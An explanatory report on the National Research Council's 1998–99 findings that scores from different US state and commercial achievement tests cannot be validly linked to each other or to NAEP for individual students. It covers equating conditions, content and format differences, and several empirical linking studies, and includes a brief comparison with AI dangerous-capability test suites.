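# The US National Research Council's findings on linking different state tests to a common scale, and what they imply for comparing AI hazard tests

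## What Congress asked and what the committees answered

The United States has no national school examination. States choose or write their own achievement tests, commercial publishers sell others, and a score on one test has no fixed meaning on another. The National Research Council (NRC) carries out studies for the US government on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1998 and 1999, two of its committees examined whether a formula could convert a student's score on one state's test into the equivalent score on another state's test, or on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey test that reports results for groups of students. Linking means expressing scores on one test in terms of another, by statistics or by judgment. The committee that studied linking found it infeasible for the full range of tests then in use and for the scores of individual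 students, but it left room for limited links between very similar tests.

### The dispute over national tests

Congress asked about linking because of a dispute over President Bill Clinton's proposal for Voluntary National Tests in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. Clinton proposed the tests in his 1997 State of the Union address, and states and districts could choose whether to adopt them. Each test would take two 45-minute sessions in a single day, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests, Year 2* (1999), and parents would learn their child's level on NAEP's achievement scale (basic, proficient or advanced). The administration argued that parents would press for higher standards only once they knew how their own child compared with national and international averages, according to Riddle's briefing for Congress, *National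 Tests* (1998).

Some critics expected the tests to give the federal government influence over what schools teach. Others, including members of the Congressional Black Caucus, saw no enforceable safeguard against misuse of the results. Advocates for immigrant children objected that the reading test would be only in English. Diverse magazine reported that the House of Representatives voted 295 to 125 in September 1997 to forbid spending on the tests, with Republican leaders and African American and Hispanic Democrats on the same side. Only seven states had agreed to take part.

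Opponents also had a counter-proposal, which was to link the many tests American students already took to each other and to NAEP. If statisticians could do this, parents would get their national comparison without a new examination, and the national tests would look redundant, as Lawton (1997) pointed out in *Test Proposal To Be Tested by Experts*. Lawton also quoted an early sceptic, Edward Haertel, a testing specialist at Stanford University and a member of NAEP's governing board, who said, "If you want to have comparable scores, you've got to use the same test." Haertel knew of at least three failed attempts in twenty years to make different tests comparable, and one with mixed results.

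The compromise became Public Law 105-78, enacted on 13 November 1997. It allowed work on the national tests to continue under the control of NAEP's governing board, but barred the government from trying them out on students or administering them that fiscal year. In Section 306, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether anyone could develop "an equivalency scale" for comparing scores from commercial and state tests with each other and with NAEP. The interim report was due on 15 June 1998 and the final report on 1 September. Education Week (1998) reported that Representative Bill Goodling, who chaired the House education committee and was a leading opponent of the tests, intended to wait for the June report before deciding how to handle national testing in pending legislation.

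Congress did not say how it wanted to use the links. In *Purpose and Scope of the Study*, part of the National Academies' interim report, the committee that studied the question assumed that Congress saw linking as a possible substitute for the national tests. Under that assumption, a rough comparison of states would not be enough. Linking would have to provide what Clinton had promised, a score for each child that parents could compare with a national benchmark.

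### The two committees

In January 1998 the NRC set up its Committee on Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests, chaired by Paul Holland, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. The linkage committee reviewed earlier linking studies, concentrating on the two subjects and grades in Clinton's proposal. It issued an interim report in June 1998 and a final report, *Uncommon Measures*, in 1999.

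Policy makers accepted the answer, then asked whether a state could place some NAEP questions inside its own test and derive a national score from the responses. In the autumn of 1998 Congress ordered a study of that too, in Public Law 105-277, and the NRC set up the Committee on Embedding Common Test Items in State and District Assessments. Its chair, Daniel Koretz, had served on the linkage committee. In its report, *Embedding Questions* (1999), the embedding committee took the linkage committee's evidence and conclusions as given and looked for a common measure that did not depend on linking. It defined a common measure as a single scale on which a score supports the same inferences from one place to another and from one year to the next. Its answer for individual students was also negative.

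No state ever gave the Voluntary National Tests. In late 1998 Congress barred spending on trials of any federally sponsored national test without specific authorization, and the ban is still in the U.S. Code (Title 20, §1232j).

### Why NAEP gives no individual scores

NAEP has tested samples of American students since 1969. To cover a subject broadly without testing any student for hours, its designers split the questions among students, a technique known as matrix sampling. Each student gets one booklet, generally with three 15-minute blocks of questions or two 25-minute blocks, and different students get different blocks. Statisticians then pool the answers to estimate the distribution of scores in a state or the nation.

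The drawback of NAEP's design, the National Research Council explained, is that no student answers enough questions to earn a valid individual score. No single booklet represents the whole assessment either. A state test that gives every child a full set of questions therefore has no proper individual NAEP score to link to, only an estimate based on part of the assessment.

The linkage committee did not regard this as a permanent obstacle. Researchers could give a national sample of students the test they wanted to link and a long version of NAEP, with perhaps six blocks, which would probably place each student on the NAEP scale with reasonable precision. But the few efforts of this kind had produced limited and mixed results, and a longer booklet would not reduce the differences between NAEP and the other test.

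NAEP reports scores on a scale from 0 to 500. Score differences are hard to interpret without the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how far scores spread around their mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the mean. Within a grade, NAEP's SD is about 30 to 35 points, so a 10-point gap is roughly a third of an SD. In 2026 NAEP's governing board voted 16 to 3 for a schedule that allows state-level results in more subjects and grades, including eighth-grade science and twelfth-grade reading and mathematics, according to The 74's *Experts were worried about NAEP future but now its expanding* (2026).

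### Thermometers and tests

The linkage committee explained linking to readers outside the field by comparing it with converting temperatures. An American who hears that Paris has reached 35 degrees Celsius can multiply by 9/5 and add 32 to get 95 degrees Fahrenheit. That conversion is exact and never changes, and some test links come close to it. For example, the publishers of the SAT, the college admissions test, adjust scores from its many forms so that a 600 means much the same on each.

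The National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, another part of the interim report, calls the comparison between linking tests and converting temperatures "only a partial analogy". Both thermometers measure the same simple quantity. Two fourth-grade reading tests each sample questions from a very large domain (the whole body of knowledge and skill a test is supposed to cover), and their samples may be quite different, so a child can do well on one test and badly on the other. The temperature formula also holds by definition, whereas statisticians have to estimate a test link from the scores of particular students, so the link carries some error even when the tests' content matches perfectly.

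Another risk is that statisticians can always compute a linking formula, even when the two tests measure different things. They could, for example, convert reading scores into mathematics scores. The results would look like mathematics scores, but nobody could say what they meant.

Measurement error is another thing that thermometers mostly spare their users. A student who took a second version of a test the next day would probably get a somewhat different score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not error of this kind, and it runs from 0 to 1:

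reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose two tests each have a standard deviation (SD) of 30 points, but one has a reliability of 0.91 and the other 0.75. Their measurement errors then have SDs of 9 and 15 points. Scores from the less reliable test keep their larger margin of error when they are linked to the other test's scale, and the National Research Council warned that some users will overlook this.

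### Kinds of link, and what equating requires

The linkage committee distinguished several kinds of link, from the strictest to the loosest:

- Equating makes scores interchangeable, and applies only to forms of one test built to the same plan.
- Calibration puts tests with the same framework but different lengths or statistical properties on one scale, such as a short screening form and the full test.
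- Projection predicts scores on one test from scores on another by regression, in one direction only.
- Statistical moderation lines up the score distributions of tests with different plans, taken by different groups.
- Social moderation lines up distributions by people's judgment.

Equating and statistical moderation can use the same calculation, distribution matching, which treats scores at the same percentile as equivalent. If 122 on test X and 257 on test Y are both at the 75th percentile, a 122 on X converts to a 257 on Y. Whether this counts as equating depends on how the test makers built the two tests and on who took them.

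Projection uses a slightly different formula. Write M for the mean of each test, S for its SD, and r for the correlation between the two tests, which is 1 when they rank and space students identically and 0 when they have no linear relation. For a student who scores x on test X, the simplest matched and projected scores on test Y are:

matched score = M(Y) + [S(Y) ÷ S(X)] × (x − M(X))

projected score = M(Y) + r × [S(Y) ÷ S(X)] × (x − M(X))

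Suppose two tests, X and Y, both have a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A student who scores 310 on test X gets a matched score of 310 on test Y but a projected score of 298, because the best prediction for an unusually high scorer is closer to the average. Projecting the 298 back to test X gives about 288 instead of 310, so projection is a sound way to predict scores but does not make them interchangeable.

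For equating there is an agreed list of conditions. Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen (2009), in *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts*, took it from a 2006 chapter by Holland and Neil Dorans:

1. Same construct: both tests measure the same knowledge and skill.
2. Equal reliability: both measure it with the same precision.
3. Symmetry: the formula from Y to X is the inverse of the formula from X to Y.
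4. Equity: test takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
5. Population invariance: the link comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.

Tests that differ in reliability fail the equity condition, because a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable one, which offers a better chance of a flukishly high score. Population invariance is the easiest condition to check with data. Linn and colleagues reasoned that if the data for girls and boys yield different linking formulas, the two tests must measure different things, whatever their titles.

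Moses (2025) gives a stricter list in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. Reliability must be high as well as equal, and a sixth condition requires the same measurement circumstances, including timing, instructions and scoring. Differences in the tests' stakes, or in how people prepared for them, can also undermine an equating. Moses treats the conditions as aspirations that real tests seldom meet in full. Two forms of the SAT come close, but two states' mathematics tests, written to different curricula and used for different purposes, fall far short.

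### The four conclusions

The linkage committee's verdict depended on its definition of "feasible", which combined validity and practicality. A link is valid if it supports the inferences people are likely to draw from the linked scores, and practical if someone can calculate it at a reasonable and manageable cost. Cost was a concern, since linking eight reading tests in the 1970s had taken more than $1 million, but validity was the central criterion and determined the verdict.

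The interim report contained two conclusions, and the final report added two more. In substance the National Research Council found that:

1. It is not feasible to compare the full array of current commercial and state achievement tests with one another on a single linking scale.
2. It is not feasible to report individual students' scores from that full array on the NAEP scale, or to convert them into NAEP achievement levels.
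3. Under limited conditions it may be possible to calculate a link between two tests, but several factors affect what the linked scores can support: the tests' content, format and margins of error, their intended and actual uses, and the consequences of their results. Where tests differ on any of these, some limited interpretations may be defensible and others not.
4. Links between most existing tests and NAEP, for reporting individual scores and achievement levels, will be problematic. Unless a test closely resembles NAEP in content, format and uses, the link is likely to be unstable and may mislead.

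After its interim report, the committee looked at linking smaller groups of tests. It was little more optimistic about this, because the difficulty came mostly from how much the tests differed and only partly from how many there were.

These findings are narrower than a claim that different tests cannot be compared. They do not cover equated forms of one test or publishers' routine linking of a new edition to the old one. They mainly concern individual scores, and the committee recognized that a link too imprecise to classify a child might still be accurate enough to compare schools or districts. The committee also did not set a limit on acceptable error. Policy makers and educators would have to decide how much imprecision they could accept for a given purpose, and the committee expected responsible people to disagree.

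The report stated that its conclusions did not imply that the country should or should not have national tests. In practice, they weakened the opponents' alternative without vindicating Clinton's plan, which had its own linking problem because the new tests were supposed to report results in NAEP's achievement levels. The content would have been close to NAEP's, since the test developers worked from its frameworks. But the uses would have differed, because NAEP has no consequences for the children who take it, while a published score for each child might.

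Comparing AI hazard tests raises the same problem as comparing state tests. Before releasing a new AI model, a developer may test whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These test tasks are called a hazard suite, and the developer reports its methods and results in a system card. When two developers use different suites, a reader who wants to know which model is more dangerous has no way to convert one score to the scale of the other, much like a family that moves between states with a child's test results. Two suites can also differ in the factors listed in the linkage committee's third conclusion, which are content, format, margin of error, use and consequences. The incentives may even be reversed, since schools usually gain from high scores, while a developer may have to delay or restrict a model that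 scores high on a hazard suite.

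## How the tests differed in content, format and scoring

For its first kind of evidence, the linkage committee compared the content of state tests, commercial tests and NAEP, how students had to answer, how scorers marked the answers, and which students took part. It found substantial differences on all of these points.

### Samples from a large domain

Because no test can cover its whole domain, two tests with the same name may measure different skills. The National Academies gave two examples in the interim report. One state's eighth-grade mathematics test might focus largely on multiplication, division and other number operations, while another state's might stress pattern recognition and other preparation for algebra. One fourth-grade reading test may emphasize vocabulary and basic comprehension, while another may emphasize critical evaluation of an author's themes.

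According to the National Research Council, reading tests tend to emphasize one of four skills: word recognition, passage comprehension, vocabulary, or "reading inquiry", which means finding and combining relevant information from separate passages. The correlations among the four are moderate to low, so a child's standing can depend on which skill the test maker chose. In mathematics, most test publishers had adopted the 1989 standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, but only in general terms, and the mix of topics at a particular grade could still vary.

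A test's purpose also affects which questions it samples from the domain. Designers who want to rank individual students use as few questions, from as few parts of the domain, as they can without losing reliability. Designers who want to hold schools accountable sample broadly and include complex tasks, partly because they expect teachers to teach what the test covers. Two mathematics tests can therefore differ a great deal even when both are good.

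### Why a conversion table cannot repair a difference in content

An invented example shows how such differences affect a link. Tests X and Y each have 40 one-point questions. X has 30 on arithmetic and 10 on algebra, while Y has 10 on arithmetic and 30 on algebra. Ana is good at arithmetic but has learned little algebra. Ben is fairly good at arithmetic and very good at algebra.

| Student | Arithmetic answered correctly | Algebra answered correctly | Total on test X | Total on test Y |
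|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30% | 27 + 3 = 30 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | 21 + 9 = 30 | 7 + 27 = 34 |

A conversion table has one entry for a score of 30 on test X, so it gives Ana and Ben the same score on test Y. An entry of 18 is right for Ana but 16 points too low for Ben. An entry of 26 is wrong by 8 points for both, and any other entry is wrong by more than that for at least one of them.

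The example contains no measurement error, so more reliable tests would not help. Data from more students would give a more exact average for everyone who scores 30 on test X, but Ana and Ben would still be far from that average.

Separate scores for arithmetic and algebra would solve the problem here. Test Y has a third as many arithmetic questions as test X and three times as many algebra questions, so dividing the arithmetic points by three and tripling the algebra points gives the correct scores of 18 and 34. This can't be done with only a total score, and it works only when both tests cover the same topics. If test Y also included geometry, Ana's and Ben's answers on test X would provide no direct evidence of their geometry skills.

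Differences in curriculum can cause the same error for whole states. Suppose most students in one state resemble Ana, because schools there teach algebra late, and most students in another resemble Ben. A link computed in the first state would convert a 30 to about 18 and underestimate the scores of students in the second by about 16 points. The National Research Council pointed out that this kind of bias affects every student in the same direction, so a larger sample does not reduce it and even a state's average can be wrong. The link also fails population invariance, because the two states' data yield different links.

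### The inventory of state tests

The National Research Council illustrated the variety of state testing with an inventory from a survey by the Council of Chief State School Officers, in which state officials described their programmes for 1996–97. Twenty-five states listed tests developed with a commercial publisher to the state's own specifications, and some also listed a standard commercial test. Six listed the ninth edition of the Stanford Achievement Test, while Hawaii still used the eighth. Others used the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, the California Achievement Test or another publisher's product. New York listed seven testing programmes. Vermont had a voluntary programme that included portfolios of students' work, Wyoming tested only vocational education, and Nebraska had no statewide programme.

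The big commercial tests looked alike but differed in their frameworks, emphasis, difficulty and methods of choosing questions. School officials often picked a test because of these differences.

The number of tests was also a practical problem. Linking each of 15 tests directly to every other takes 105 links (15 × 14 ÷ 2), and the National Academies noted that each would need its own data, analysis and validation. California ran into this problem after its legislators decided in 1996 to let school districts choose their own tests from an approved list and asked the state education department for a scale to compare the results. Publishers and others submitted more than 40 tests. The state gave up on the scale and chose one test for all its schools. According to the National Research Council, many people had also feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum,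 since schools could earn money for high scores. In the invented example, a district full of students like Ben would choose test Y.

### What different question formats measure

Tests also differed in how students had to answer. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others were constructed-response, which means students wrote their own answer, anything from a single number to a whole essay. One mathematics question on the 1992 NAEP asked fourth-graders to show, with words and pictures, how José could have eaten more pizza than Ella when Ella said they had eaten the same amount. Education Week reported that about 23 percent could answer it, with varying degrees of correctness.

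Familiarity with a test's format can affect scores. The National Research Council warned that students who have never had to write long answers may leave such questions blank even when they know the material. If one test uses a familiar format and the other does not, the link between them reflects practice with the format as well as achievement.

Tests in different formats can also measure different skills. Scores on multiple-choice questions about grammar, punctuation and editing may correlate with the quality of a student's prose, but few people would say that they measure the same thing. In Maryland, the same students took a state test made up entirely of written tasks and a commercial multiple-choice test that covered a broader range of traditional objectives. The correlations between their scores suggested that the tests measured somewhat different aspects of achievement.

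Question format can affect comparisons between states. Robert Linn, Lorrie Shepard and Elizabeth Hartka scored the multiple-choice and short-answer questions separately in NAEP's first state-by-state mathematics assessment, held in 1990. According to the National Academies, the rank order of the states changed with the format.

These findings were also a problem for Clinton's proposed tests, which were to use NAEP's achievement levels. The National Research Council reported that the plan called for 80 percent multiple-choice and 20 percent constructed-response questions, whereas NAEP's split was about 50–50.

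### The 78 percent and 3 percent result

The National Research Council committee gave an extreme example of how question format affects achievement levels. It reported that in one subject on the 1990 state assessment, 78 percent of students would have reached NAEP's basic level or higher based on the multiple-choice questions, but only 3 percent based on the extended-response questions, which require a long written answer.

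The date is probably wrong. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that Congress had scheduled only eighth-grade mathematics for the 1990 trial. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) gives the same two figures for fourth-grade reading in 1992. There, the 78 percent covers all questions that scorers marked simply right or wrong, including short-answer ones.

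Of the fourth-graders in the NAEP assessment, 78 percent scored above the minimum for the basic level that was set using right-or-wrong questions, but only 3 percent scored above the minimum set using extended-response questions. This gap came from the way panels of judges set the two minimums, so it doesn't show that most students did well on one kind of question and almost all failed the other. For the right-or-wrong questions, each judge imagined a student on the borderline of the basic level and estimated the student's chance of answering each question correctly, which produced a minimum of 190.6 on the NAEP scale. For the extended-response questions, the judges chose real students' answers that seemed typical of the borderline, which produced a minimum of 281.1.

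The comparison therefore mixes the effect of format with the effect of two different judging procedures. When the judges used the first procedure for both formats, 87 percent of fourth-graders were at basic or above in reading on the multiple-choice questions and 70 percent on the short-answer questions, a much smaller gap. In fourth-grade mathematics, the shares were 80 and 52 percent for basic, but 19 percent on both formats for proficient.

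Researchers never found a definitive explanation for the larger gap. The judges may have expected more of students on written questions, the two formats may have tested different skills, or the procedures may have caused it. Evaluators from the National Academy of Education advised NAEP's governing board not to report achievement levels until someone could explain the gap, but the board combined the different minimum scores into a weighted average. The 78 and 3 percent result is good evidence that a student's achievement level can depend heavily on a test's mix of questions and how they are judged, but much weaker evidence of how differently students perform on the two formats.

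### Scoring by people

Machines can score multiple-choice answers cheaply and with almost no inconsistency. Constructed responses need human scorers, and the reliability of the scores depends on how specific the scoring guide is, how expert and well trained the scorers are, and how closely their agreement is monitored. The National Research Council reported that several studies found students' handwriting influenced the scores. Because states' scoring practices varied, their tests could differ in reliability even when the questions were similar, and a link between them could change each time students took the tests.

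Scoring guides also differ in what earns credit. Two states might ask nearly the same mathematics question, but one might give credit for a sound method with a wrong answer while the other gives none. This difference would remain even if each state scored its own test consistently.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

States gave their tests at different times of year. Some had classroom teachers give them, and others used outsiders. States also had different rules for whether students with disabilities or limited English took the test as usual, took it with help, or didn't take it at all.

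An accommodation changes how a student takes a test but not what the test measures. Common examples are Braille, large print, a different schedule and a scribe who writes down spoken answers. A modification changes what the test measures, as when a teacher reads a reading test aloud and it becomes a test of understanding spoken language. The National Research Council warned that when only one of two tests allows accommodations, linking them is in some respects an attempt to equate results from two different populations.

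Commercial tests were also hard to compare because their publishers often reported a student's percentile rank, which is the share of a norm group that scored lower. The norm group is a sample of students who take a new test before its general release, and each publisher chose its own. If two students were both at the 85th percentile, one relative to a strong group and the other relative to a weak one, no one could tell from the percentiles alone how much better the first student had done.

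### The 1986 reading anomaly

Even NAEP's own staff had trouble keeping results comparable from one assessment to the next. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores dropped sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out changes in the assessment process as the cause, or estimate their effect from existing data.

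The US Education Department appointed a 15-member panel, chaired by Edward Haertel, to investigate. Rothman reported that the panel mostly blamed changes in how the test was designed and given. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more questions about their backgrounds. The spread between low and high scorers had widened, and the panel suggested that the changes had hurt weaker students most. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because stricter graduation requirements could have led more weak students to drop out before they could be tested at age 17.

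One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the declines were real and that a shift away from phonics, for example, might have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel answered that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

NAEP tested students again in 1988 to find out. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, the follow-up report by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), gave Chall a little support. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) said the report had concluded that reading declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988. But the steep drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The National Research Council explained that the researchers had found a number of very small effects that together made a substantial difference, though none could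 have caused the drop alone. The follow-up report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend report.

The linkage committee took the NAEP anomaly as a warning that small differences between tests can change results. NAEP's results shifted even though it had reused questions within a single testing programme run by the same organization. Two states' tests usually differ in many more ways.

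### How much the differences matter

Comparing documents can show that tests differ, but not how much the differences would change students' scores. The committee's examples describe what tests might emphasize, and its inventory names tests without analysing their questions. The effect of a content difference also depends on the students. If most students who are good at arithmetic are about as good at algebra, few pairs of students will differ as much as Ana and Ben, and a conversion table could be roughly right for most students.

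When Virginia replaced the Iowa Tests with the Stanford test in 1997, reviewers judged that the content in some subjects was too different for a meaningful link. In eighth-grade mathematics, however, the correlation between students' scores on the two tests was 0.81, which is high but still leaves about a third of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some changes of format also matter more than others. The National Research Council noted that the research available in 1999 had found little difference between paper and computer versions of tests, but large differences between hands-on tasks and computer simulations of them.

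Experts who inspect two tests can therefore overestimate the problems a difference between them will cause, or miss those problems, as NAEP's staff did in 1986. The committee concluded that anyone proposing a link needs data on how students' scores on the two tests are related, and it examined the studies that had collected such data.

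## Links made by matching score distributions

The cheapest way to link two tests is to use scores that already exist. A state has its students' scores on its own test, and NAEP has scores for a sample of students from the same state, so a statistician can match the two distributions without testing anyone again. But the statistician doesn't have a pair of scores for any one student, so they cannot calculate the correlation between the tests and have to assume that the two sets of scores come from equivalent groups. Researchers used this method for the earliest links between state or commercial tests and NAEP, and most of their results were discouraging.

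### Two ways to match distributions

Linear linking matches only the mean and the SD, so it converts a score one SD above the mean on test X to the score one SD above the mean on test Y. Equipercentile linking matches the whole distribution, percentile by percentile.

Suppose test X has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, and test Y has a mean of 250 and an SD of 30. A 60 on test X is one SD above the mean, so the linear rule converts it to 250 + 30 = 280. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, 60 and 280 are both at the 84th percentile, so the equipercentile rule gives the same answer. But if test X is easy and many students score near the top, a 60 might be at the 90th percentile. The equipercentile rule would convert it to 288, the 90th percentile on test Y. The National Research Council recommended the linear rule only when the two distributions have about the same shape.

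Both rules require the same strong assumptions. According to the National Research Council, the tests should have the same content and format, and students should take them at the same time and under the same conditions. The two groups of students should also be randomly assigned from one population. If the group that took test Y was stronger by 10 points on test Y's scale, every converted score will be 10 points too high, and nobody can detect the error from the two distributions alone.

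Two tests can have matching score distributions even when they measure unrelated things. Johnson (1998), in *Linking The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and The Third International*, illustrated this with invented data. One pair of tests had nearly identical distributions but a correlation of only 0.02, as might happen with tests of physical strength and mathematics. Another pair had visibly different distributions and a correlation of 0.98.

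Researchers therefore have to check this kind of link indirectly. They can compute it separately for different states, groups or years and see whether the links agree, which is a test of population invariance. They can also use the link to predict a group's results on the second test, then compare the prediction with the group's actual results.

### One commercial test score in four states

Ercikan (1997), in *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress*, tested whether a link computed in one state would hold in others. She used four states that had taken part in NAEP's 1990 eighth-grade mathematics assessment and had also given statewide tests from the same publisher. One state used the California Achievement Test and the other three used the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills, according to Linn and Kiplinger (1994), in a paper with the same title. Ercikan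 used the publisher's conversions to put all the scores on the California Achievement Test's scale, then computed an equipercentile link to NAEP for each state.

The four links disagreed. The National Research Council reported that a score of 56 on the California scale, which was about average, became 254, 260, 268 or 274 on NAEP, depending on which state's link was used. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 0.6 SD. A score at the national median according to one state's link was between the 57th and 72nd percentiles according to the other three.

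High scores had the same problem. A 90 on the California scale became anything from 305 to 325 on NAEP. At the time, the proficient level began at 294 and the advanced level at 331, so a 20-point error covered more than half of the proficient level. Linn and Kiplinger estimated that samples of this size would produce standard errors of only a couple of points, so chance cannot explain the spread.

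Ercikan's design could not show why the states' links differed. The National Research Council listed four possible causes: the states used different tests, the tests' content matched NAEP's only moderately, student motivation may have varied by state, and the student populations differed. Each state supplied only one link, and the states could differ in all these ways at once. To isolate the effect of the test, for example, a researcher would need comparable students taking different tests.

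Differences in content are a plausible cause, because the publisher's tests covered only about half of NAEP's objectives, as Johnson noted. States whose schools taught more of the other half would do better on NAEP than expected from their commercial test scores. But the same result could arise if students in one state took NAEP less seriously than students in another.

Ercikan concluded that such a link could support only rough estimates of the percentage of students at each NAEP level. Pooling the four states' data would have produced a single conversion table, but that table would have averaged four links that disagreed, and it could have been wrong for every state.

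### Boys and girls, 1990 and 1992

Linn and Kiplinger also linked statewide tests to NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics scale in four states, two of which used the Stanford Achievement Test. They had data from two years, so they could check whether a link from 1990 still worked in 1992. The two states with the Stanford test also recorded students' sex, which allowed separate links for boys and girls.

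In the first of these states, the boys' data gave higher NAEP equivalents than the girls' data, especially for low scores:

| Stanford score | Percentile in the state | NAEP equivalent from boys' data | NAEP equivalent from girls' data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 95th | 311 | 308 | 3 |
| 65 | 50th | 258 | 250 | 8 |
| 34 | 10th | 213 | 202 | 11 |
| 28 | 5th | 200 | 189 | 11 |

The second state had a similar pattern, with a gap of 8 points at the 10th percentile and almost none at the top. (The study's abstract reports that the links diverged for high scores, but its tables clearly show that they diverged for low scores.) The National Research Council summarized the gap for low scorers as about 10 points, or 0.3 SD.

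In practice a state would use one link for everybody. In the first state, the combined link converted a Stanford score of 28 to 196, 7 points higher than the girls' own link gave and 4 points lower than the boys'. Low-scoring girls would therefore look better at mathematics on the NAEP scale than girls at the same point in the distribution were.

Linn and Kiplinger suspected that differences in content were responsible. Experts in an earlier study had sorted the Stanford test's questions into NAEP's five areas of mathematics, and most fell into numbers and operations. If content was the problem, linking the Stanford test to NAEP's separate scale for that area should have brought the results for boys and girls closer together, but it did not, and the largest gaps were still 10 points in one state and 11 in the other. Matching the broad topic was therefore not enough, though content may still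 have played a part, since two sets of questions about numbers can test different skills.

The second check applied the 1990 links to the 1992 state scores and compared the predictions with the actual 1992 NAEP results. At the median, the predictions were off by 0, 1, 2 and 5 points in the four states. This matches the National Research Council's summary, which put the shifts between 0 and 0.15 standard deviations. Predictions for the strongest and weakest students were worse, with errors as large as 10 points.

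An error of 5 points can hide most of the change a state wants to measure. In the second Stanford state, the median NAEP score rose from 251 to 257 in two years. The link predicted a rise to only 252, so officials who relied on it would have missed 5 of the 6 points gained.

Linn and Kiplinger could partly explain the shifts. Scores tend to drop when a state introduces a new form of a test, then climb over the next two or three years as teachers and students get used to it. This pattern fits the errors in both Stanford states. The first state began using its form in 1990 and was using it for the third time in 1992, and its NAEP results were lower than predicted. The second switched to a new form in 1992, and its better students did better on NAEP than predicted. The other two states had used the same form for years, yet one link predicted too low and the other too high, and the researchers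 could not explain either error.

They judged the method reasonable for estimating a state's average but not for comparing students at the top or bottom. They expected much better results from tests built to a common framework, but none of these tests were.

### Judges and percentiles in Iowa

Waltman (1997), in *Using Performance Standards to Link Statewide Achievement Results to NAEP*, compared two ways of finding the scores on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills that corresponded to NAEP's basic, proficient and advanced levels. She used mathematics scores for fourth-graders in Iowa's public schools. The two methods were equipercentile linking and social moderation, in which judges read NAEP's descriptions of the three levels and decided what score a student at each level should reach on the Iowa test.

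The judges set the minimums low enough that more students counted as basic, proficient or advanced on the Iowa test than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggested that a mismatch between the Iowa test and the skills in NAEP's descriptions might be the reason. The equipercentile link came much closer to NAEP's percentages. A close match for the whole state was almost guaranteed, because the method works by matching percentages, but the link was also reasonably accurate across different types of community. The community results are better evidence for the link, and more favourable than Ercikan's or Linn and Kiplinger's results, though they come from a single state.

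Some of the students took both tests, which let Waltman check whether individual students reached the same level on each. Agreement was low to moderate. It was worst at the advanced level, where the two tests classified two-thirds or more of the students differently. Changing how the minimum scores were set didn't fix this.

The link caused only part of the disagreement. NAEP's estimates for individual students are imprecise, so even a perfect link would have misclassified some of them. Regardless of the cause, telling a parent that a child was "advanced" on NAEP, based on an Iowa score, would often have been wrong.

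### The NAEP–TIMSS link and the check in Minnesota

The most favourable evidence came from a link between NAEP and the Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tested students in 41 countries in 1995. Most US states had NAEP results but no TIMSS results of their own. The National Center for Education Statistics, the Education Department's statistics agency, wanted to estimate how each state would have compared with other countries. There wasn't enough money to give both tests to the same students, so the agency matched the distributions of scores on the two tests.

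Johnson used the linear rule, because the US distributions of the two tests had similar shapes. Each test had a national sample of about 7,000 eighth-graders in mathematics. For public schools, the formula was:

predicted TIMSS mathematics score = 2.493 × NAEP score − 176.55

A NAEP average of 284, for example, gives a predicted TIMSS average of about 532. It helped that reviewers judged the tests' content similar enough for broad comparisons and that neither test had consequences for students. But students took TIMSS in the spring of 1995 and NAEP in the winter of 1996, and a larger share of NAEP's questions required a written answer.

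Minnesota offered a way to check the link, because its eighth-graders had taken part in both assessments as a state. Researchers predicted its TIMSS results from its NAEP results and compared them with its actual ones. The National Research Council reported these figures:

| Share of Minnesota students | Predicted from NAEP | Actual TIMSS result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, in the international top 10 percent | 6% | 7% |
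| Mathematics, in the international top half | 62% | 57% |
| Science, in the international top 10 percent | 16% | 20% |
| Science, in the international top half | 69% | 67% |

The committee called the close matches encouraging. Johnson and Siegendorf (1998), in *Linking The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) and The Third International*, also sorted 41 countries into those whose mathematics average was higher than Minnesota's, lower, or not significantly different. They did this with both Minnesota's predicted score and its actual score, and every country except England landed in the same group both times.

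However, the check was not very demanding, because the margins of error were wide. The prediction for the top half in mathematics ranged from 54 to 71 percent, and the actual result from 49 to 66 percent. Minnesota's predicted average in mathematics was 532, with a standard error of 6.4 points, and its actual average was 529, with a standard error of 8.4. The difference between the two averages therefore had a standard error of about 10.6 points, so the check could easily have missed an error of up to about 20 TIMSS points. That is equivalent to 8 NAEP points, which is larger than the smallest difference between Ercikan's four states and about the size of the gap between boys and girls at the median in Linn and Kiplinger's first state.

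Johnson also computed the link separately for several groups of students. For a student with an average NAEP mathematics score, the predicted TIMSS score was 503 using the boys' data and 497 using the girls', a much smaller gap than Linn and Kiplinger found. The prediction was 478 using the private-school data and 502 using the public-school data. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the private-school figure had a standard error of 13 points, so a substantial difference was still possible.

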